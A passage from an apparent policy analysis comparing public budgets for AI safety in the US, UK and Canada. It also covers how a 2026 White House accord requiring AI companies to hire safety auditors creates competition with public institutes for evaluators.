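The NAIRR figure is based on an assumed equal split of resources among the priorities. Safety probably gets much less than an equal share, because the priority that includes it also covers scientific discovery. OpenAI's gift of up to $1 million for safety, evaluation and social effects is under 2% of the total for private gifts to which NSF assigns a dollar value.

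For the US centre, the estimate counts evaluations, standards and the monitoring of AI progress as safety work, and leaves out overheads:

($24.6 million + $13.7 million) ÷ $52 million ≈ 74%.

If the centre divides its actual $10 million the same way, it spends about $7.4 million a year on safety, a twelfth of UK AISI's budget.

In addition to funding research chairs, Canada's federal government has committed C$100 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute and C$150 million to LawZero. That is about a tenth of the C$2.5 billion it has promised for the two bodies, the chairs, computing and turning research into companies. The comparison is rough because the commitments cover different periods, and the share for safety could be higher because some of the computing will support safety research.

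The critics are right that general programmes spend most of their money on science or on making AI more useful. A government that wants safety research can't assume that cheaper computing or more professors will produce much of it. UK AISI's record is a better guide to what a government can get from an institution whose purpose is safety.

### Competing with auditors for the same people

Public institutes have new competitors for staff. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to let an independent external auditor assess their internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law.

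The companies have since agreed to dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have independent board members meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

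If each of the six companies wanted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need

6 companies × 6 evaluators = 36 people.

That is more than the US centre's whole staff in March. Some auditors will come from accounting and consulting, since checking a company's controls takes different skills from testing a model. But Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, and few people do. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR, so evaluators are already recruiting from the companies as well as from one another.

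Evaluators outside government also have money to hire. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, seven times the US centre's annual allotment, though the money may have to last several years. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, which can presumably set salaries without a finance ministry's approval.

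A public institute can let its researchers test and compare models from several developers, as UK AISI already does. Private evaluators may not be able to do this, because AI companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to protect their secrets. Someone who wants to know whether a fault is specific to Claude or common to all frontier models would have a good reason to accept the lower salary at a public institute.
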